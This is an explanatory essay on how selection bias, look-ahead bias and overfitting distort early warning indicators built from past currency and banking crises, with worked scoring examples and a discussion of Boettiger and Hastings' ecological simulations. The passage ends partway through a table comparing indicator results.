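# Selection and look-ahead bias in warning indicators built from past crises

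## How a warning indicator is scored and where hindsight enters

A warning indicator is a measured quantity that people read as a warning when it crosses a set threshold. Central banks and international lenders watch these quantities for signs of financial trouble, such as an exchange rate far above its long-run trend or foreign reserves falling unusually fast. Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues (2017) mention similar systems for tsunamis, earthquakes, droughts and epidemics in *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data*.

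Builders of warning indicators start from past crises because they have little else to go on. Theory may suggest that an overvalued currency is vulnerable, but it doesn't establish whether the danger begins at 10% overvaluation or at 30%. To estimate that point roughly, builders collect known crises, look for variables that moved unusually beforehand, and set each threshold where it would have flagged many of the crises without constant false alarms in between. An indicator built this way will nearly always perform well on the crises used to build it. It tends to do worse on later ones, a pattern that *The Challenges of Predicting Economic Crises* (Berg and Pattillo, 2000) reports for currency crisis models generally.

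### The crises of the 1990s

Much of the evidence on this problem concerns currency crises, in which a currency suddenly loses much of its value or the central bank spends heavily from its reserves to hold the rate. Such crises struck the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992–93, Mexico in December 1994, and Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and South Korea in 1997. *Assessing Financial Vulnerability* (Goldstein, Kaminsky and Reinhart, 2000) puts official spending on the failed defence of the European currencies at $150 billion to $200 billion. Mexico's economy shrank by 6% in 1995. In May 1997 forecasters expected Thailand's economy to grow by 7% the following year, but it contracted by 8%.

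The indicators that investors already watched gave little warning of the Asian crisis. Before it began, the extra interest that lenders demanded on Indonesian, Malaysian and Philippine securities was flat or falling, and the two largest rating agencies downgraded almost none of the worst-hit countries in the preceding 18 months. An outside evaluation of the International Monetary Fund's monitoring, quoted in *Assessing Financial Vulnerability*, found that the Fund had largely missed the danger everywhere except in Thailand.

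Economists therefore looked for better indicators in ordinary macroeconomic data. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) sets out the influential signals approach, which treats any reading beyond an indicator's threshold as a signal that a crisis may follow within 24 months. Mexico's crisis directly inspired much of this work, according to *Are Currency Crises Predictable* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999), and researchers could then test it on the Asian crisis.

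### The scoring table

An observation is one country in one period, such as a month or a year. A signal is an observation in which the indicator is beyond its threshold. The warning window is the span of time before a crisis in which a signal counts as correct. An observation is tranquil if no crisis follows it within that span.

An invented record covers 15 countries over 40 years, or 600 country-years, and each country has one crisis. With a warning window of two years, 30 country-years are pre-crisis and 570 are tranquil. The indicator signals in 18 of the 30 and in 57 of the 570. Every observation falls into one of four cells, which the currency crisis papers label A to D.

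| | Crisis within the window | No crisis within the window | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | A = 18 | B = 57 | 75 |
| No signal | C = 12 | D = 513 | 525 |
| Total | 30 | 570 | 600 |

Five measures come out of these cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of pre-crisis observations in which the indicator signals | A/(A+C) | 18/30 = 60% |
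| False-alarm rate | Share of tranquil observations in which the indicator signals | B/(B+D) | 57/570 = 10% |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | False-alarm rate divided by detection rate | [B/(B+D)] / [A/(A+C)] | 0.10/0.60 = 0.17 |
| Precision | Share of signals that precede a crisis within the window | A/(A+B) | 18/75 = 24% |
| Base rate | Share of all observations that precede a crisis within the window | (A+C)/(A+B+C+D) | 30/600 = 5% |

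A precision of 24% means that 57 of the 75 signals were false, which may be too many for an official who has to act on each one. But without the indicator, the estimated risk of a crisis in any year would be 5%. With it, the estimate rises to 24% in a year with a signal and falls to about 2% (12 in 525) in a year without one. Overall accuracy doesn't show this improvement. The indicator classifies 531 of the 600 country-years correctly, or 88.5%, while a rule that never signals gets 570 right, or 95%, but misses every crisis.

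An uninformative indicator has a noise-to-signal ratio of 1, because it signals at the same rate before crises as in calm times. *Early Warning System* (Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky, 2000) describes such an indicator as issuing as many false alarms as good signals, which is true of the rates but not of the counts. In the invented record, an indicator that signalled in 10% of pre-crisis years and 10% of calm years would give 3 good signals and 57 false alarms.

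The noise-to-signal ratio also leaves out how rare crises are, and precision depends heavily on that. In odds, the link is exact:

precision / (1 − precision) = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] ÷ noise-to-signal ratio

In the example, the base odds are 30 to 570, or 1 to 19. Dividing by the noise-to-signal ratio of one-sixth gives odds of 6 to 19, which is a precision of 6 in 25, or 24%. If the base rate were 1% instead of 5%, the same ratio would give a precision of under 6%. The effect also appears in Reinhart and colleagues' results, where share prices had a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.46 for both banking and currency crises. Precision was 23% for banking crises and 48% for currency crises, because about 12% of observations preceded a banking crisis and about 29% preceded a currency crisis.

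The detection rate counts observations, but some studies count crises instead, and treat a crisis as called if the indicator signalled at least once in the window. The two counts can differ widely. The 18 good signals in the invented record could come from 9 crises with a signal in both years, leaving 6 missed, or they could be spread over all 15. *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work* (Edison, 2000), a Federal Reserve study, extends the signals approach to 28 countries. In its results, the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for prices) ranked first on noise-to-signal ratio but fifteenth on the share of crises called. It had signalled for long stretches before several crises and not at all before many others.

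Papers also number the errors differently. Berg and Pattillo call a false alarm a Type I error, while Edison calls it a Type II error, so plain names like "false alarm" are safer.

### Selection bias, look-ahead bias and overfitting

A builder can compute each of these measures in-sample, on the cases used to build the indicator, or out-of-sample, on cases kept aside. The results can differ a lot. In Berg and Pattillo's pamphlet for general readers, the best of four models caught half the crises in-sample and a third out-of-sample. Hindsight can make a score look too good through three separate errors, and an out-of-sample test does not detect all of them.

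Selection bias arises when a builder picks cases or indicators by a rule related to the outcome. In the invented record, every country is included because it had a crisis. If the builder adds ten countries that never had one, with 40 years each, and the indicator signals in 10% of those years too, the record gains 40 false alarms and no good signals. The base rate drops from 5% to 3% and precision from 24% to 16%, though the indicator hasn't changed. If the indicator signals more often in the added countries than in the original 15, the noise-to-signal ratio also gets worse. Edison notes that a country usually has to have had at least one crisis to enter a study of this kind, and expects the resulting bias to be small in a large and diverse sample. That seems a fair expectation for how indicators rank against each other, but it is less safe for precision, which depends directly on the mix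 of countries.

Look-ahead bias arises when a test uses information nobody had at the date being tested. Boonman and colleagues trace how one indicator's value for 2012 changed. A forecast from 2011 put it at 4.5, and one from early 2012 put it at 0.2. The first official figure, in 2013, was −2.3, and revisions then took it to −7.2 and −6.9. If a reading below −5 counts as a signal, a test on the 2015 figures finds a signal for 2012, but anyone who looked at the indicator in 2012 saw 0.2 and no signal. Economists call a series as it stood on a given date a data vintage.

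Overfitting means fitting accidents of the known cases that will not recur in new ones. If 100 data series unrelated to crises each signalled at random in one year out of ten, about seven would signal by luck in at least six of the 30 pre-crisis years. Those seven would have a detection rate of 20% or more and a noise-to-signal ratio of roughly 0.5 or better. Real series tend to stay high or low for years at a time, which makes the problem worse. If each series signalled in both years of a window or in neither, about 18 of the 100 would pass the same mark. A builder who reported only the series that passed would have a set of indicators that looked respectable but had no predictive power. Berg and Pattillo warned that, with few crises and many candidate variables, a search "may yield spurious success".

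Each error can occur without the others. A researcher who chooses a single indicator in advance, on theoretical grounds, has not searched among candidates and so is unlikely to have overfitted, but testing the indicator on revised data still introduces look-ahead bias. A researcher who carefully uses only the original data vintages can still overfit them.

Overfitting, look-ahead bias and selection bias need different remedies. Trying fewer candidate indicators or using more crises reduces overfitting, and testing on crises not used to build the indicator reveals it. Adding crises does not reduce look-ahead bias, because each new case can carry the same advantage, so the tester has to use the data as they stood at the time. None of these remedies removes selection bias. If the held-out cases were chosen by the same rule as the rest, the indicator will do well on them too, so only choosing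 cases by a different rule will help.

A single decision can involve more than one of the three. The after-the-event model of the Asian crisis in Berg and Pattillo's pamphlet used five variables. Four had appeared in earlier models, but the fifth, short-term foreign debt relative to reserves, was "suggested largely after the Asian crises". The model gave fairly high warnings for South Korea and Indonesia, and the debt ratio was the key variable in both. Adding the variable after seeing those crises was selection by outcome, and presenting the result as what a model would have shown in 1996 would add look-ahead bias. Including the debt ratio isn't necessarily overfitting, because a country whose creditors can demand more than it holds in reserves is exposed to a run. The ratio may well work again, but its success on South Korea and Indonesia can't count as evidence that it will.

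A disappointing later score does not prove that hindsight was to blame. Berg and Pattillo attribute the weaker out-of-sample results to a change in the crises themselves, which involved new factors that the earlier models had left out or underweighted.

### Where each error enters

The work has four steps (assembling the cases, choosing the indicators, collecting the data and running the test), and each lets hindsight in differently.

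The main danger in choosing cases is selection bias. It can arise when a sample includes countries because they had a crisis, or when it omits calm periods because nobody thought them worth recording. The second problem is harder to notice because any false alarms in those periods are also missing from the table.

Overfitting is most likely to arise when researchers choose indicators and thresholds, because this is when they search among the options. Selection bias also enters if a known crisis suggested the indicator. Thresholds can also introduce look-ahead bias. The signals approach sets each threshold at a percentile of a country's own past readings, for example to mark the highest 20%. If those readings run from 1970 to 1995, a test of whether the indicator would have signalled in 1980 uses fifteen years of data that did not yet exist.

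Look-ahead bias enters the data step most obviously through revisions, but gaps in the data can also select which cases are scored. In Edison's study, the indicator that signaled before the largest share of crises was the yearly change in short-term debt relative to reserves, which did so before 11 of 12. Her sample held 91 crises, but the debt figures began only in 1986 and covered 9 of the 28 countries, so most of the crises could not count for or against the indicator. The countries with figures may also differ from those without.

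When an indicator is scored on whether a crisis follows within 24 months, nobody can mark a month as tranquil until two years have passed. Berg and Pattillo therefore ended the estimation data for the signals model in April 1995, because someone using the model in April 1997, just before the Thai crisis, could not yet have known how any later month would turn out. If they had extended the data to the end of 1996, the thresholds would have been based partly on the Asian crises they were meant to predict.

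## Assembling the cases: what counts as a crisis, and which non-crises to include

Before filling in the scoring table, a builder has to decide which events were crises and when each one began. Those decisions determine which observations count as pre-crisis and which as tranquil, so they affect every indicator's score. The invented record assumed 15 crises, but a real list depends on how crises are defined. Researchers who use different definitions, or apply the same definition to a longer run of data, can identify different crises.

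### Two rules for currency crises

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart date currency crises with a monthly index of pressure on the currency. They add the percentage fall in the currency to the percentage fall in the central bank's reserves, after scaling the reserves so that both parts vary equally. As Berg and Pattillo describe the rule, a crisis occurs when the index exceeds its mean by more than three standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how far readings typically lie from their mean.)

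If a country's exchange rate typically moves by 2% a month and its reserves by 8%, each percentage point of reserve loss counts a quarter as much as a point of currency depreciation. A month in which the central bank holds the rate but loses 40% of its reserves scores 10, the same as a month in which the currency falls by 10% and reserves don't move. The index can therefore detect attacks that the central bank fought off as well as those that succeeded.

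Frankel and Rose (1996), in *Currency Crashes in Emerging Markets*, apply a fixed rule to annual data, counting a crisis when the currency depreciates by at least 25% and by at least 10 percentage points more than in the previous year. The second condition excludes countries where high inflation pushes the currency down by a similar amount every year, so a 65% depreciation that follows a 60% one is not a new crisis. The rule also leaves out successful defences of a currency. Berg and Pattillo report that this is because changes in reserves are a noisy measure of central bank intervention and most of the countries controlled interest rates for long periods.

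Under this rule no country had a crisis in 1997. Berg and Pattillo blame the annual data, because the Asian devaluations came towards the end of the year. This can happen when the annual figure is an average. In an invented case, a dollar costs 25 units of local currency for nine months and 40 for the last three. By December the dollar costs 60% more than in January, but the average for the year is 28.75, only 15% above the old rate. If the rate stays at 40, the next year's average is 39% higher, and the rule puts the crisis in that year. A test that stopped at the end of 1997 would have had no crisis to detect.

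Edison compared the Frankel and Rose rule with the index across 28 countries and found many more differences. The rule misses several crises in Denmark, Finland and Sweden. It finds more crises than the index does in Brazil and Peru, probably because the index compares each month with the country's own history, so a large fall may not stand out in a currency that often falls. The two methods give much the same dates for Indonesia and Colombia.

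The choice between the two rules depends on who needs the warning. An official who has to defend an exchange rate wants warning of every serious attack, while a company with debts in dollars mainly cares whether the currency will fall. The builder needs to choose the definition before seeing how the indicators perform, but familiar crises can influence even that choice. Edison lowered the cutoff from 3 standard deviations to 2.5 because the lower figure produced more crises and matched the Kaminsky list better. This is reasonable when the aim is to replicate earlier work, but it means she set the rule for finding crises partly from a list of known ones. Her replication still found 70 crises where the original had 72, with different dates in some countries, and she could see no obvious reason for the mismatch.

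The choice of crisis definition seems to matter less for ranking indicators than one might fear. When Edison scored the indicators again using the Frankel and Rose dates, the real exchange rate still had the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, although the order below it changed. She concluded that the indicators performed about equally well with either set of dates. But the definition matters a great deal for an out-of-sample test, because predicting a crisis that it leaves out doesn't count as a success.

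### How a later crash erases an earlier crisis

The crisis threshold depends on the pressure index's mean and standard deviation over the whole sample, so whether an event in 1975 counts as a crisis depends partly on what happened in 1997. Suppose the threshold is three standard deviations above the mean. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, the threshold is 15, and an event of 16 counts as a crisis. If a much larger crash later raises the standard deviation to 7 while the mean stays near 0, the threshold rises to about 21 and the event of 16 no longer counts.

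A short crash can do this because the standard deviation depends on squared distances from the mean. In a 25-year monthly record, four extra months with readings of about 43 would raise the standard deviation from 5 to 7.

Using data up to April 1995, Edison's index identified five crises in Malaysia. When she extended the data to the end of 1999, the index identified only the 1997 crisis and none of the original five. The crisis dates for South Korea, Thailand, Pakistan and Singapore also changed. By contrast, every crisis that the Frankel and Rose rule identified in the shorter sample also appeared in the longer one.

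Her totals suggest the same thing. She counted 91 crises in the 28 countries up to April 1995 and 94 up to the end of 1999. About 15 of the 94 occurred in the last five years, so roughly ten earlier crises must have dropped out of the count.

Removing a crisis from the record can raise or lower an indicator's scores. Suppose one of the 15 crises in the invented record is removed, and the indicator had signalled in both years before it. Those two good signals become false alarms. Precision falls from 24% to 21%, and the detection rate falls from 60% to 57%. If the indicator had missed that crisis altogether, its detection rate would instead rise to 64%, because the miss would no longer count against it.

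This is look-ahead bias in the outcome rather than in the indicator. A researcher working in 1996 would have set thresholds using five Malaysian crises. A test that uses the 1999 list fits that researcher's model to a different history. One remedy is to recalculate the mean and standard deviation at each date from earlier data only, although the crisis cutoff will then be unstable in the early years, when there is little history. A fixed cutoff such as 25% avoids the problem but ignores how much each currency normally moves.

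A few months of hyperinflation can cause a similar distortion within a single country's record, by raising the crisis threshold so high that sizeable devaluations in calmer years fall below it. Edison therefore followed earlier work and split these countries' records in two, with a separate index for months that followed six months of inflation above 150%.

### Dating banking crises

Banking crises are harder to date than currency crises because no single price can be used to identify them, as the exchange rate can for currency crises. Most studies use lists that researchers compiled afterwards from official reports, histories and press accounts. *Systemic Banking Crises Revisited* (Laeven and Valencia, 2018) provides one of the most widely used lists. Its definition requires both clear signs of distress in the banking system, such as runs, heavy losses or closures, and a significant government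 response.

Requiring a policy response makes the list of crises easier to check, but it also makes the definition of a crisis depend on what the government does. If a government acts early and contains the trouble cheaply, the episode may never qualify as a crisis. A correct warning then counts as a false alarm, though it would have counted as a success if the government had waited.

Lo Duca, Koban and colleagues (2017) address part of this problem in *A new database for financial crises in European countries*. They used an index of financial stress to identify candidate episodes, then asked national authorities to judge which were systemic crises. They also separately listed episodes of stress that fell short of a crisis. Someone building a warning indicator can use that list to check whether the indicator distinguishes such episodes from crises.

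Hindsight can still influence expert judgement, because compilers know how each episode ended. A string of bank failures before a deep recession is more likely to appear in the histories than the same failures before a quick recovery. The start date can also be uncertain. If banks made bad loans for years, began to report losses in 1989 and closed in 1991, a compiler could defend either 1989 or 1991. Moving the date from 1991 to 1989 shifts a two-year warning window back to 1987 and 1988, so a signal in 1990 no longer counts as a warning.

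In *Banking Crises Without Panics*, Baron, Verner and Xiong (2021) instead looked for large falls in bank shares, using returns from 46 countries between 1870 and 2016 and a main cutoff of 30% in a year. They found several crises that earlier lists had missed. They also found that heavy losses at banks tended to precede weak lending and output even when depositors did not panic, so a list that depends on visible panics leaves out damaging episodes.

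Investors set share prices without knowing what will come next, which is an advantage in dating crises. But share prices also fall for reasons unrelated to banks, and many countries had few listed banks for much of the period. Baron and his co-authors therefore used narrative evidence alongside the prices, which brings back some of the judgement that the prices were meant to replace. Anyone who uses their dates should also be careful with share prices as a warning indicator. If bank shares slide for two years and the slide defines the crisis, a share-price signal during the first year is partly an early measurement of the outcome.

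### The disturbed years after a crisis

An economy doesn't return to normal in the month after a crisis. Reserves may still be low and output may still be falling, so some indicators keep signalling. The scoring table counts these signals as false alarms unless another crisis follows within the window. In Mexico, for example, Edison's indicators kept signalling from May to December 1995, after the crisis of December 1994, but none signalled in 1996.

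Edison counted the months after a crisis as tranquil. She suggested this as one possible reason her model never estimated the chance of a crisis at more than 50% for any country. Reclassifying those months would also have meant recalculating the noise-to-signal ratios, which she left for later work.

The size of the distortion depends on the indicator. In the invented record, the year of each crisis and the year after it account for 30 of the 570 tranquil country-years. If the indicator signals in 15 of them, leaving out all 30 reduces the false alarms from 57 to 42 and raises precision from 24% to 30%.

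For an indicator of overvaluation, the bias can instead make the indicator look better than it is. The currency is undervalued after a crash, so the indicator gives no signal, which counts as correct. This improves its results only slightly in a table of signals, but the effect can be larger in a regression that compares average readings before crises with average readings in all other periods. Undervalued currencies after crashes lower the second average, so the difference between the two averages is larger than the difference between pre-crisis and ordinary calm periods.

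In *Towards a New Early Warning System of Financial Crises*, Bussiere and Fratzscher (2006) use the term "post-crisis bias" for the distortion caused by grouping recovery periods with ordinary calm. To avoid it, they use a model with three states: calm, the approach to a crisis, and the recovery from one.

Deleting the aftermath of each crisis is easier, but it works badly when crises come close together. Edison's index dates one Mexican crisis to February 1982 and another to December 1982. Deleting the two years after the February crisis would remove most of the year before the December one. Keeping those months is also a problem, because foreign reserves signalled in 8 of the 24 months before December 1982, and some of those signals may have been after-effects of the February crisis rather than warnings of the December one.

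### Keeping only a few calm years

Collecting good data takes time, so someone building an indicator may study every crisis closely and add only a few tranquil years for comparison. Suppose the builder keeps all 30 pre-crisis years in the invented record but draws 30 of the 570 tranquil years at random. The indicator signals in 10% of tranquil years, so it should signal in about 3 of the 30 drawn.

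| | Full record | 30 pre-crisis and 30 tranquil years |
|---|---|---|
| Good signals | 18 | 18 |
| False alarms | 57 | 3 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Base rate | 5% | 50% |
| Precision | 24% | 86% |

The smaller sample gives the correct detection rate and noise-to-signal ratio, but it overstates precision because the builder dropped 540 calm years, which raised the base rate of crises from 5% to 50%. An official who read that 86% of signals preceded a crisis would badly overestimate the chance that a crisis will follow the next signal.

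King and Zeng (2001) describe a correction in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*. It needs one figure from outside the sample, the true base rate. In odds it is:

corrected odds = sample odds × [true base rate / (1 − true base rate)] ÷ [sample base rate / (1 − sample base rate)]

In the small sample, the odds of a crisis after a signal are 18 to 3, or 6. The true base odds are 1 to 19 and the sample base odds are 1 to 1, so dividing the sample odds by 19 corrects them. The result is 6/19, a probability of 24%, as in the full record. For years without a signal, the sample odds are 12 to 27, a probability of 31%, and the same correction lowers this to the true 2%.

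King and Zeng wrote the correction for logistic regression, a model that adds up the indicators' effects on the log-odds of a crisis (the natural logarithm of the odds). The signal has the same estimated effect in both samples, an increase of 2.60 in the log-odds. Only the intercept differs. This is the log-odds of a crisis when there is no signal, and it is −0.81 in the small sample and −3.76 in the full record. The difference is the logarithm of 19, and subtracting it from the small sample's intercept corrects every probability in the model. Counting each of the 30 tranquil years 19 times would give the same result here.

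The correction assumes the builder drew the calm years at random. People who pick comparison years by hand tend to choose years everyone remembers as calm. If the indicator signals in only 1 of 30 such years, the apparent precision is 95% and the corrected figure is 49%, still twice the true precision. The formula doesn't correct for this because it adjusts only for how many calm years are missing, not which ones.

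Even a random draw of 30 calm years is small enough that chance alone could easily produce anything from 1 to 6 false alarms, and the corrected precision would then range from 49% down to 14%. Where calm years are easy to collect, there is little reason to include only one for each pre-crisis year.

### Countries that never had a crisis

The statistical method sometimes discards non-crises without the builder intending it. Many crisis models include a fixed effect for each country, a constant that accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as the quality of their institutions. For a country that never had a crisis, lowering the constant always improves the fit, so no finite estimate exists, and statistical software usually drops the country.

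Pigini, Pionati and Valentini (2025), in *Grouped fixed effects regularization for binary choice models*, found that systemic banking crises are so rare in Laeven and Valencia's data that a standard fixed-effects model could not use the whole dataset. The remaining sample is selected on the outcome, and the model is no use to an official in a country that has not yet had a banking crisis.

Their alternative sorts countries into groups with similar average readings on the indicators and gives each group one constant. A country without a crisis can share its constant with countries that had crises, so it stays in the sample, and the model can estimate the risk of a country's first crisis. Treating the members of a group as alike introduces some error. In simulations by Pigini and her co-authors, the bias-corrected estimator did at least as well as the standard corrected methods when a few groups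 could capture the differences between countries.

The definition of a crisis can also remove countries from the sample. When Edison switched to the Frankel and Rose dates, 5 of her 28 countries had no crisis before the end of 1995 and effectively fell out of the analysis. A stricter definition therefore reduces the number of crises and can also exclude the calm periods of countries that no longer have any crises.

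### When selecting collapses creates the pattern

In the examples so far, the indicator was informative, but a poor choice of calm years exaggerated its value. Ecologists have shown that selecting cases by their outcome can also produce a warning pattern where no danger was building up.

Some researchers study sudden shifts such as the collapse of a fishery or the end of a glacial period. In one theory, conditions slowly worsen until the system reaches a tipping point, and the system recovers more slowly from small shocks as it gets closer to that point. The variance of the readings should then rise, and so should their autocorrelation, meaning that each reading resembles the one before it more closely. Researchers have often tested these signs on historical records that they chose because a sudden shift had occurred.

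But a system can also collapse by bad luck while conditions stay the same. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor’s Fallacy*, asked whether records of such accidents would show the same signs. They simulated a population in which births and deaths occur at random, at rates that depend on the population's size *n*:

births = 500*n*² / (*n*² + 200²)  
deaths = 0.5*n* + 180

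With these values, births and deaths balance at a population of about 500 and again at about 250. The upper balance is stable, so a population that drifts from 500 to 450 or 550 tends to return. Below the lower one, deaths exceed births and the population heads for extinction. Boettiger and Hastings held every parameter constant, so the population never moved closer to a tipping point and a sound warning method should not have detected one approaching.

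Each simulation ran for 50,000 time units, and 266 populations collapsed by chance. The analysis of each collapse used a stretch of data that ended just before it, while the population was still above the point of no return. Variance and autocorrelation were calculated in a sliding window half as long as the stretch.

They used Kendall's tau to see whether each measure was rising. A pair of values in a series rises if the later value is higher and falls if it is lower. Tau is the number of rising pairs minus the number of falling pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. In the series 1, 3, 2, 4, five pairs rise and one falls, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. A series that always rises scores 1, and one that always falls scores −1.

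For both variance and autocorrelation, tau was strongly positive more often before the 266 collapses than in a random sample of all the runs. A researcher who had only the collapsed populations would have seen the expected warning signs and might have concluded that conditions had been getting worse. A second model, in which a population under predation can settle at either of two levels, showed the same bias.

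The preprint gives the number of runs as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another, so its 266 collapses could mean a base rate of 1.3% or 27%. The larger number of runs is almost certainly right, because the preprint also puts such collapses at 1% of simulations. The smaller number may be the size of one batch, since Boettiger's code for a later version of the analysis, in *Prosecutor Fallacy As Large Deviations*, runs 20 batches of 1,000.

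The bias comes from how a stable population collapses. The further it falls below 500, the more strongly it tends to recover, so a slow decline to 250 is very unlikely. The populations that do reach 250 get there through a quick run of chance losses. During that run, each reading is close to the last, which raises autocorrelation, and far from the usual level, which raises variance. Because the run comes at the end of the record, both measures appear to rise as the collapse approaches.

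To cut the final run out of the data, a researcher would have to know the population's normal level, which would itself be changing if conditions were worsening. Someone watching the population at the time couldn't make the cut, because they wouldn't know that a collapse was coming.

Boettiger and Hastings also tried a narrower test. They fitted a model of a system approaching a tipping point, with one parameter for the speed of the approach. The parameter should be negative when the system is getting closer and about zero when it is stable. None of the 266 estimates differed from zero, so the model-based test raised no false alarm. They caution that this doesn't prove the method immune to the bias. The simulations also couldn't show whether the test detects a real approach to a tipping point, because none of them included one.

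The paper's title refers to a courtroom error. In *People v. Collins* (1968), a prosecution witness calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The lower court treated this as the chance that the defendant was innocent, and the California Supreme Court reversed the conviction. People make the same mistake with warning indicators when they take a high detection rate to mean high precision.

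### Drake's objection and the reply

The ecologist John Drake took a more hopeful view of the result in *Early warning signals of stochastic switching* (2013). According to *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2013), he argued that the bias could be used to forecast collapses that happen by chance, which researchers had thought impossible to predict.

Suppose, for illustration, that variance rises in 60% of the runs that collapse and in 30% of the others. Among 20,000 runs with 266 collapses, rising variance would give about 160 correct signals and 5,920 false alarms. Its precision would be only 2.6%, but that is twice the base rate. Its noise-to-signal ratio would be 0.5, so by the usual scores it would be an informative indicator.

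Boettiger and Hastings replied that the pattern accompanies any large excursion, whether or not a collapse follows. They repeated the analysis on the population model, this time selecting runs with a large enough fall. They also tried a process that has only one resting point and so cannot collapse into another state:

d*X* = −α*X* d*t* + σ d*B*

Here *X* is the distance from the resting point, α is the strength of the pull back towards it, and σ is the size of the random shocks d*B*. With α = 5 and σ = 3.5, *X* has a standard deviation of about 1.1. Boettiger and Hastings selected runs in which *X* fell to −4 or below. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise before these excursions too, even though *X* would return to normal after every one.

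They drew the explanation from the mathematics of large deviations. The typical wait for an excursion of size *L* grows with exp(*L*²/σ²), but the excursion's duration grows only with log(*L*/σ). By these formulas, doubling the size from 2σ to 4σ multiplies the wait by about 160,000 but only doubles the duration. Large excursions are therefore extremely rare but fast, so any warning they give is equally brief and leaves little time to act.

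Despite the reply, the pattern may still carry some information. A population that has dropped from 500 to 300 is in more danger than one at 500, and rising variance may reflect that drop. But a simple count would also reveal it. The indicators were meant to warn that a system had become more fragile before an excursion began, whereas this pattern only indicates that an excursion is under way.

Currency indicators can have the same weakness. In Edison's study of Mexico, three indicators based on foreign reserves signalled only in December 1994 during the two years before the 1994 crisis, as the crisis began. Falling reserves are also one of the two parts of the index that defines a crisis. A builder who counts such a signal as a success treats detecting a crisis as predicting it. Ending the warning window at least a month before the crisis date would mostly prevent this.

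Experimenters can avoid the selection problem by running many copies of a system and keeping the ones that don't collapse. Nobody can do that with national economies, but historical studies can search for episodes that looked dangerous and passed. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* did this for stock markets. Variability rose before every known crash in the study, so a sample of crashes alone would have given a perfect detection rate. But the study also examined less famous periods of rising prices and found seven strong increases in variability with no crash afterwards.

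More history of the same kind will not always show whether an indicator can tell crises from non-crises. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified whole classes of systems that always show the warning signs and never have a critical transition. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* likewise notes that other mechanisms can produce statistically identical patterns, and it recommends comparing similar systems and checking any trend against an understanding of how the system works. The most useful non-crises are therefore those that most closely resemble crises, such as a lending boom that ended quietly or an overvalued currency that drifted back without a crash. Randomly chosen calm years are still needed to estimate how often the indicator gives false alarms, since a set of only near misses would overstate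 the rate.

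## Choosing indicators and thresholds when crises are few

After selecting the cases, the builder chooses indicators and thresholds, and overfitting is most likely at this stage. The signals approach makes these choices in a fixed order, so it is fairly easy to find which ones depend on crises already known. Researchers still use its scoring rule. In *Markov-switching and noise-to-signal ratio approach for early detection of currency crises*, Sugiyanto, Nirwana and colleagues (2026) combine the rule with a model that switches between economic states. But in *Predicting financial crises*, El-Shagi, Knedlik and von Schweinitz (2013) note that the approach never became popular among academics, because it cannot distinguish a good fit by chance from real predictive power.

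### The signals approach step by step

Kaminsky and colleagues began with 15 candidate indicators, which they picked because theory linked them to currency crises and because monthly data existed. Seven concern a country's dealings with the rest of the world:

- exports
- imports
- the terms of trade (export prices relative to import prices)
- the real exchange rate's deviation from its trend
- foreign reserves
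- broad money (cash and most bank deposits) relative to reserves
- the gap between foreign and domestic real interest rates

The other eight are domestic:

- output
- share prices
- credit relative to GDP
- bank deposits
- the money multiplier (broad money relative to the money the central bank issues)
- money balances in excess of what the economy seems to need
- the real interest rate
- the ratio of lending rates to deposit rates

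Most of these variables are measured as the percentage change over 12 months. Known crises can already influence the list, since economists wrote much of the theory to explain those crises.

The second step is to express the threshold as a percentile of each country's own readings, with the same percentile for every country. For credit growth, the 80th percentile might be 12% a year in one country and 45% in another. Using the same percentile limits the fitting, because the builder chooses one number per indicator instead of one for every country.

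Third, the builder tries different percentiles and keeps the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio. Here the known crises determine the choice directly. In the invented record of 600 country-years, three thresholds might give these results:

| Share of readings that signal | Good signals (of 30) | False alarms (of 570) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
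| 5% | 9 | 21 | 30% | 3.7% | 0.12 |
| 12.5% | 18 | 57 | 60% | 10% | 0.17 |
| 25% | 24 | 126 | 80% | 22% | 0.28 |

The rule picks the strictest threshold, although it misses 70% of pre-crisis years. Kaminsky and colleagues wanted thresholds that balance false signals against missed crises, but the ratio doesn't guarantee a balance. El-Shagi and colleagues found that minimising it sometimes removes nearly all the false alarms and most of the warnings as well. More recent studies often maximise a measure of usefulness instead:

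usefulness = min(θ, 1 − θ) − θ × (1 − detection rate) − (1 − θ) × false-alarm rate

The weight θ measures how much the official minds missing a crisis compared with raising a false alarm. With θ at 0.5, the three thresholds score 0.13, 0.25 and 0.29, so the loosest one is best under this rule.

Fourth, the builder drops any indicator with a ratio of 1 or more and combines the rest. In the composite that Berg and Pattillo tested, each indicator that is signalling adds the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio to the total. An indicator with a ratio of 0.25 adds 4, and one with a ratio of 0.78 adds about 1.3. This uses the known crises a second time, because an indicator that did well on them by luck gets a larger weight as well as a place in the composite. The weighting scheme was also one of several, as Kaminsky (2000), in *Currency and Banking Crises*, compared four composites and preferred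 the one that used each indicator's track record.

The last step turns the composite into a probability. If 40% of past months with a given total were followed by a crisis within 24 months, a new month with that total gets a 40% chance of a crisis in the next 24 months. This figure comes from the same crises that determined the thresholds and weights.

### Which indicators held up

Berg and Pattillo re-estimated the model in-sample for 23 countries, using data from 1970 to April 1995. They found eight informative indicators, that is, indicators with ratios below 1. The original study had found the same eight and four more: output, share prices, the money multiplier and the interest rate gap. Berg and Pattillo also reran the model on the original 20 countries and printed the original ratios beside their own. The table adds the later estimates by Reinhart and colleagues for 25 countries.

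| Indicator | Original study, 20 countries | Berg and Pattillo, same 20 countries | Berg and Pattillo, 23 countries | Reinhart and colleagues, 25 countries |
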